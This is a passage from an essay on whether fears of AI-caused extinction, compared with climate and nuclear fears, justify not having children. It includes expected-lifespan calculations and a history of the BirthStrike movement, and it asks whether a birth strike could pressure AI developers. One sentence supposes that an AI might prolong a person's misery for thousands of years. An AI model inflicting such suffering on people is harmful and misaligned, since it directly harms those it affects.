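| 10% | 72.5 years | 74.0 years |
| 20% | 65.0 years | 68.0 years |
| 50% | 42.5 years | 50.0 years |
| 99.99% | 5.0 years | 20.0 years |

A 10% risk of death at five lowers the child's expected lifespan to 72.5 years, about today's world average, and few people think the average baby should not have been born. But the child in this example either dies at five or lives to 80. Some parents would accept a certain 72.5 years for their child but not a 10% chance of death at five.

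The calculation also values a short life only in proportion to its length. Some people value early childhood more highly than that, since many children are happy then. Others think dying at five is a tragedy that the good years before it can't make up for. Dread can also spoil the parents' years with the child, even if extinction never happens.

Outcomes worse than death could matter more than any of this. If a child has a 1% chance of a life of extreme misery as well as the 10% chance of dying in an extinction at age five, that leaves an 89% chance of living to 80. Counting each good year as one unit, the outcomes other than misery contribute 0.89 × 80 + 0.1 × 5 = 71.7 units to the expected total. The total would fall below zero only if the miserable life were worse than minus 7,170 units, or about as bad as 90 full lives are good. That is hard to imagine in an ordinary lifespan. An AI might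 make it possible by prolonging misery for thousands of years, but such an AI might also prolong good lives. For people who think preventing misery matters much more than creating happiness, even a small chance of the miserable life may be decisive.

### Slow decline and sudden death

Climate change does its damage gradually, and money helps people cope with it. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that children in rich countries will hardly notice the difference in their daily lives. He points out that California let golf courses keep watering their lawns during severe droughts, and that it could redirect this water if people were going thirsty. He makes an exception for very low-lying cities such as Miami and Venice, and advises worried residents to consider moving rather than give up having children.

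Alexander is too confident about daily life, since wildfire smoke and extreme heat already keep well-off people indoors. His claim that rich countries will survive is more convincing. He accepts that his reassurance also depends on where the child is born, because he expects some subsistence farmers in poor countries to starve or become refugees. The climate argument against having children is therefore strongest for the families who have done the least to cause climate change.

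A wealthy couple can protect their child from flooding by moving to higher ground, but moving wouldn't protect the child from human extinction caused by AI. The child would survive only if companies and governments controlled the technology or if the danger was never as great as the couple feared.

Parents can also get much better information about the climate than about AI. Scientists disagree about how bad the damage from warming will be, but Alexander quotes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as saying that human activity has "virtually no chance" of causing a runaway greenhouse effect like the one on Venus. There is no such agreement about AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts p(doom) at 99.99%, while LeCun considers doom from AI much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton, whose own figure is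 10% to 20%, says that anyone who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess". After Jacob Coxon warned on television that humanity might be gone in five years, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told readers not to worry about that scenario, though he takes other harms from AI seriously (*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, 2026).

Averaging the experts' estimates doesn't solve this, because the result depends mostly on how seriously a couple takes Yampolskiy. If LeCun's estimate counts as zero and Hinton's as 15%, the average is 7.5%, which gives the child in the example an expected lifespan of about 74 years. Adding Yampolskiy's estimate raises the average to 38% and cuts the expected lifespan to about 51 years.

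### Is it the same fear in both cases?

In the online discussion, the parent of the toddler suggested that the questioner's distress resembled the feelings that make people reluctant to have children because of climate change. On this view, people decide against children because the world feels frightening and out of control, and their decision has little to do with the child's interests.

There is some support for the idea that gloom about the future is general, and that the same person could attach it to the climate one year and to AI the next. *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026) describes an "existential mood", a set of assumptions that people in a given period share about how likely human extinction is and how soon it could come. The title quotes a political scientist who spoke to Torres in about 2017, years before most people worried about AI. An essay on falling births from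 the Economic Hardship Reporting Project (2026) describes a general insecurity among young adults who have lived through the Great Recession and the pandemic and now compete with AI for entry-level jobs.

But arguments about the facts do make a difference to some people, which would be surprising if their decisions rested on the feeling alone. When Alexander published his essay in 2021, many readers commented that nobody really forgoes children because of the climate. One called it "a neat excuse" for avoiding the responsibilities of parenthood. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021) covered these comments, along with replies from people who had been seriously considering not having children because of the climate and said the essay had made them rethink. The respondent who stopped at one child had also changed plans when a forecast changed. These are a few people from unusually argumentative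 websites, so they show only that the feeling doesn't fully explain everyone's decision.

The two fears probably overlap a good deal. The overlap doesn't make either unreasonable, since people also feel dread when a danger is real. A proper test would follow the same people for several years, measure their general anxiety as well as their fears about climate and AI, and check whether their plans for children changed when their p(doom) did.

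### Harder centuries and the Cold War

Alexander answers fears for the child mainly by comparing its prospects with those of people in the past. Five hundred years ago, he writes, a child had about a 40% chance of dying before the age of five, and most survivors faced a lifetime of hard farm labour for a bare living. Even with a good deal of suffering from climate change, the child of well-off Americans today would be among the luckiest 1% of people in history. Anyone who thinks that child's life will be too bad to start must also think that almost nobody before 1900 should have had children. Alexander grants that antinatalists, philosophers who think nobody should ever have children, are consistent.

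People in the past had little reliable contraception, so the fact that they had children doesn't show they were right to. But Alexander's point depends only on most of those lives having been worth living, which few people would deny. It is a very good reply to the climate form of the argument, but it doesn't refute someone who thinks modern parents should meet a higher standard because they have more choice.

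The comparison also applies to a surprisingly wide range of AI forecasts. Suppose that in Alexander's example the 40% died at age one on average and the rest lived to 55. A newborn's life expectancy would then be about 33 years. In the example of extinction at age five, a child born today has a lower life expectancy than that only if the chance of extinction is above 62%.

Alexander also compares climate change with nuclear war. Even if there were a 1% chance that the scientists are wrong and climate change destroys the world, he argues, parents since the Second World War have faced a risk at least that high. He is grateful that his parents had him anyway. But only people who survived that risk can now be grateful that their parents took it. And if a 1% risk is acceptable, it doesn't follow that a 10% risk is, let alone 50%.

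Fear of nuclear war did not stop Americans from having children, since the baby boom lasted through the first two decades of the nuclear age. Raschky and Wang (2012), in *Reproductive Behaviour at the End of the World*, studied the effect of a sudden scare, the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. They compared changes in births between American states in more danger and those in less. Births rose in states nearer Cuba and in those with more military installations, which were likely targets. Lawrence (2018), citing the same study in *We Will Bury You, Part Dva*, adds that the surge came eight to ten months later and that the crisis had no average effect on births nationwide.

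The published version, *Reproductive behaviour at the end of the world* (2017), instead reports that births fell in states farther from Cuba and rose in states with more installations. The two accounts are compatible because the method measures the difference between states, which can grow whether births rise in some or fall in others. The economists conclude that people have more sex when they think they may soon die, and have fewer children when they expect to survive a catastrophe and live with its aftermath. The studies of other disasters that Lawrence lists fit this conclusion only loosely. Births fell after warnings of severe storms, but rose in Oklahoma County after the 1995 bombing and in New York after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

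If the pattern held for slower dangers, climate change would discourage births more than AI, because people expect to live with a warmer climate but not to survive an extinction. But the missile crisis lasted only about two weeks, and a surge in births nine months later probably had more to do with frightened couples having sex than with whether they wanted to be parents. Couples who worry about AI have better contraception and years to think about whether to have children.

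### Waiting to find out

Delay looks more attractive in the AI case because some of the forecasts are for the near future. A woman who is 28 now would be 33 at the end of Coxon's five years and 38 at the end of Evan Hubinger's ten-year estimate. No one deciding about children today can wait to see what the climate is like in 2080, and a child born later will live through more of the warming.

Surviving the decade would be only weak evidence that the risk had been low. Suppose she starts out thinking that a ten-year risk of 50% and one of 1% are equally likely. If humanity is still here after ten years, she should still give the higher figure about a 34% chance of having been right, because even a 50% risk leaves an even chance of survival. She would learn more from how AI developed over the decade, such as whether companies had built superintelligence and could control it. If they had not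 built it yet, the danger might still lie ahead.

Waiting also does less for the child than it seems to. If there is a 10% chance of extinction five years from now, a child born today has a 90% chance of living 80 years and a 10% chance of living five, which averages 72.5 years. If the couple wait the five years, there is a 90% chance that they can have a child who lives 80 years and a 10% chance that there will be no child, which averages 72 years. Waiting therefore prevents a possible five-year life without lengthening anyone's, and it helps only if that short life would have been worse than none.

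Meanwhile fertility falls, especially for women in their late thirties. If waiting five years leaves the couple with a 10% chance of being unable to conceive, the average drops from 72 years to 64.8. That loss is much larger than the half-year, and the couple may also end up without the child they wanted in a world that turned out fine.

The parents' own interests are a better reason to wait. The parent-to-be who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepted that someone who expects disaster within two years might not want to spend that time pregnant or looking after an infant. The first years of parenthood are often the most exhausting, and many of the rewards come later. Another respondent thought instead that people who want children should have them soon, because rapid changes in AI may demand a lot of attention and older children need less of it.

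## Refusing to have children as a protest: BirthStrike and its possible use against AI

The members of BirthStrike publicly announced their decision not to have children because they wanted it to alarm people. Couples who put off having children because of AI or the climate usually do so privately.

Blythe Pepino, the British singer who founded BirthStrike, went to a lecture in late 2018 by Extinction Rebellion, a protest movement that uses civil disobedience to demand climate action. She also read that year's report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. She was in her early thirties and had met a partner she wanted children with, but now felt that she couldn't have any. *'Too afraid to have kids'* (McMullen and Dow, 2022) reports that when Pepino talked to friends and other activists, she got the impression that they had the same fear but thought it too frightening or taboo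 to mention.

CNN (2019) dates the group to the end of 2018, but few people had heard of it before March 2019, when the Guardian and Fox News interviewed Pepino. CBN's *Scared of the Potential Danger to the Planet, Some British Women Go on 'BirthStrike'* quotes the declaration that members signed. In it, they attributed their "decision not to bear children" to "the severity of the ecological crisis" and "the current inaction of governing forces." The common motives it listed ranged from insecurity about the future to a wish to spend the time on activism.

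BirthStrike was always small. CBN counted about 60 members, and VICE counted about 90 in its early interviews. By June 2019 there were more than 330, and Pepino estimated that 80% of them were women. The Dutch publication Down to Earth Magazine later put the number of people supporting the manifesto worldwide at 700.

On Fox News, Pepino told the conservative host Tucker Carlson that BirthStrike's members were "too afraid to have kids" because they expected civilisation to break down, and that they weren't trying to stop anyone else from having children. Carlson asked whether she meant that humanity should "commit suicide", and ended by advising her to have children because "they solve a lot of problems". Pepino told CNN that she had wanted the campaign to "freak people out". The campaign also brought her rape jokes, misogyny and what she called a "violent backlash" online.

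### How the strike was supposed to work

Pepino wanted BirthStrike to spread information and did not expect fewer births to help the climate. "We're not trying to solve it through BirthStrike," she told the Guardian, in an interview quoted in *Birth Strikes, Climate Responsibility, and Hannah Arendt* (Brown, 2024). She called the strike hopeful because political action might allow its members to change their minds about having children. She was happiest when magazines like Cosmopolitan covered the group, since she thought their readers still believed all was well. If those readers learned that women who plainly wanted children were too scared to have them, they might see how grave the crisis was and press governments to act.

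Workers who walk out cost their employer money the same day. Birth strikers withhold no paid labour, so, as Brown points out, they lack one of the most effective ways of forcing governments and companies to change. Some earlier refusals had more force because plantation owners and armies wanted the children. *Soll man dem Klima zuliebe weniger Kinder bekommen?* (Kolm-Djamei, 2026) describes enslaved women on West Indian plantations who ended their pregnancies so that their owners would not get another generation of slaves. In the early twentieth century, socialist women in Germany and France refused to produce "cannon fodder". No oil company needed Pepino to have children, and a few hundred people were too few to worry a government about its birth rate. BirthStrike could rely only on publicity, which required its audience to understand the message.

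### Mistaken for population control

Much of the audience mistook BirthStrike for a campaign to persuade people to have fewer children. EcoWatch's headline, *‘BirthStrike’ Movement Encourages People to Stop Having Children*, made this mistake within weeks of the launch. Television programmes paired Pepino with campaigners for a smaller population, and journalists kept asking her about fertility rates. Pepino (2020), in *BABIES DON’T PRODUCE EMISSIONS, OUR SYSTEMS DO*, denied that the group was campaigning for population reduction and blamed the richest 10% of people instead. Rieder does want lower birth rates, but BirthStrike officially rejected that approach. A 2014 study cited by CNN supports Pepino's view that lowering birth rates would not work in time, since even a worldwide one-child policy would leave about 7 billion people in 2100.

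The mistake was easy to make, because a person who believed that having one fewer child saves 58.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would act just as BirthStrike's members did. Newspapers had publicised that research since 2017, and many people joined BirthStrike for this reason. Pepino welcomed them, but said it was hard to stop them from using the group to press their views on others. Even Kolm-Djamei's mostly sympathetic history lists Population Matters, a charity that campaigns for a smaller population, among the similar movements. Pepino came to think that the name BirthStrike itself made people think of overpopulation.

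The confusion troubled the leaders because population control has an ugly history, including compulsory sterilisation in India in the 1970s. In their closing statement they called losing control of their story "very distressing and humbling". After the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, they thought it would be "dangerous" to continue. Pepino was also burnt out and had health problems. The leaders turned the campaign into a support group called Grieving Parenthood in the Climate Crisis.

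Sources disagree about when this happened. McMullen puts it in the summer of 2021, and the Patheos post *BirthStrike Movement to Dissolve Next Week* is dated 2023. August 2020 is almost certainly right. Brown and Kolm-Djamei both give that month, and the Patheos post discusses a Guardian column that George Monbiot published then. Roepke had already reported in *What to Expect When You're Existential*, a college thesis from May 2021, that the leaders took the website down in August 2020. McMullen and Dow interviewed Pepino about the group's history in the summer of 2021, which may explain their date.

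Someone else has since taken up the BirthStrike name. In All Our Yesterdays' *BirthStrike’s Spencer Rocchi answers some questions*, Rocchi describes a splinter group that is openly antinatalist, tries to talk people out of having children and counts lower emissions among its aims. Pepino had spent more than a year denying that any of this was true of the original group.

### Testimony without a pledge, and a pledge with a condition

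Meghan Kallman and Josephine Ferorelli founded the American group Conceivable Future in the mid-2010s. It holds house parties and collects testimony about how climate change affects people's decisions about children, but it asks for no pledge. Parents can contribute too, and its guide tells them that there is no right answer and that a testimony "is not a sermon". The group also demands an end to American subsidies for fossil fuels. Ferorelli told CNN that one baby more or less makes no significant difference to carbon emissions.

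This approach avoids judging anyone, but it is much less shocking than a strike. Roepke argues that Conceivable Future still presents childlessness as a legitimate response to climate change without saying enough about people whom governments have prevented from having children.

In September 2019 the Canadian teenager Emma Lim started No Future No Children, an online pledge to stay childless until the signer could trust the government to give any children "a safe future". More than 10,000 people had joined by July 2020, many times BirthStrike's membership. The pledge made it clear that the government had to act, but politicians have little reason to fear it. An 18-year-old who doesn't plan to have children for another ten years gives up nothing in the meantime and can drop the pledge without anyone noticing.

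Pepino's refusal at 33 was a far greater sacrifice, provided people believed she wanted a child. Some critics said climate change was just a respectable excuse for staying childless. Pepino often spoke of her longing for a baby, which helped answer them, but Kolm-Djamei complains that this could suggest a woman needs children to have a full life.

### A worry for the privileged?

Koranne (2020) objected that birth strikes centre on white Westerners, whom climate change has so far affected least, and that reporters mostly featured young, middle-class white women. Others pointed out that women of colour have raised children under threat for generations, so the fear of doing so is new only to some people. Roepke stresses that in the United States, slaveholders forced Black women to bear children, and doctors and officials later sterilised Black and Indigenous women against their will. People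 who know that history may find it hard to sympathise with comfortable women who have only recently begun to fear the future.

Pepino accepted that she was privileged and said this was why she had to act. If people with time and money would not agitate, she asked, "what chance do we have?" This is a good reason to campaign, but it doesn't justify choosing a birth strike in particular. Jessica Gaitán Johannesson, a writer and woman of colour who became a co-leader of the group, came closer to the critics' view. She wrote that in a racist society, using birth as a political tool "inevitably leads to judgment" about whose children are desirable.

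The worry extends beyond white women. In a 2020 American survey that Brown cites, about 25% of childless adults said climate change was a reason they had no children. The figure was 30% among Black respondents and 41% among Hispanic respondents. The objection therefore counts more against the choice of spokespeople, and against the reporters who preferred them, than against the fear.

Quillette's *BirthStrike* (2021) makes a different complaint, calling the strike a "luxury belief", an idea that gives rich people status while poorer people suffer the consequences. It argues that wealthy women can change their minds later and buy fertility treatment, while working-class women who copy them may end up without children or a husband. It offers no evidence that a group this small had any such effect, though a pledge is less risky for someone who can afford to reverse it.

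### Who would a birth strike over AI put under pressure?

Groups that protest against AI, such as PauseAI, hold demonstrations and lobby politicians, and in September 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Brown compares birth strikes to hunger strikes because both use the protester's own body. A hunger striker can sit outside the company they are protesting against and becomes dangerously ill within weeks, whereas a birth striker looks much the same as anyone else without children.

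Governments are the most likely to mind a birth strike. Many want more births, and Quillette mentions that Hungary under Viktor Orbán offered mothers of four or more children a lifetime exemption from income tax. But the strike would have to be enormous to show up in the birth figures. The United States has about 3.6 million births a year. Suppose each woman who joined would otherwise have had one child in the next fifteen years. Lowering births by 1%, or 36,000 a year, would then require 540,000 women. Births can change by that much in an ordinary year, so officials might not notice.

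If governments noticed a birth strike over AI, they might want more AI. They worry about low birth rates partly because they will need workers, and AI companies are selling a way to do the work with fewer people.

AI companies have little reason to care about a birth strike. Over the next few years they need chips, electricity, investors and skilled staff, and this year's births affect none of these. Elon Musk, who has an AI company, might care more than most, since Kolm-Djamei reports that he considers population collapse a greater danger to civilisation than global warming. But he has kept building AI despite his own high p(doom), so a fall in births seems unlikely to stop him.

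The pressure would also come too late for anyone with a short AI timeline. Births would not fall until about nine months after a strike began. Schools would have fewer pupils after about five years, and employers would have fewer recruits after about twenty. Jacob Coxon's warning concerned the next five years, and Evan Hubinger's the next ten. A longer timeline would give the pressure more time to build, but many strikers would become too old to have children while they waited. Ferorelli noticed the same problem with the climate, where campaigners then said there were eleven years left to prevent catastrophe, about as long as many women had left to conceive.

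AI has one advantage over climate change as a cause for a birth strike, which is that its opponents could name a clear condition for ending the strike, such as an international treaty against building superintelligence. Pepino told Down to Earth Magazine that BirthStrike would last until the system changed, and it is hard to say what would have counted as such a change.

A strike could still attract attention quickly, as BirthStrike did. Unlike BirthStrike, it would probably not be mistaken for population control, because hardly anyone thinks fewer babies would slow AI down. But people who associate AI with lost jobs might assume the strikers feared unemployment. Others would repeat Carlson's charge that strikers want humanity to die out, which would be especially awkward for a campaign to prevent extinction. If AI researchers took part, cynics could call it marketing, as some did when Hubinger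 said AI could kill everyone.

The privilege objection would be weaker in one way, because extinction would kill rich and poor alike. But well-paid technology workers would still make poor spokespeople if the public thought they were ignoring the harm AI was already doing to others.

Those workers could also protest more effectively by withholding their labor. AI companies depend on skilled researchers, and if enough of them refused to work, they could delay the next model. Even one resignation can get more attention than BirthStrike did, as Coxon's post showed. A researcher who gave up having a child but stayed in the job would make a much greater sacrifice, and the company would lose nothing.
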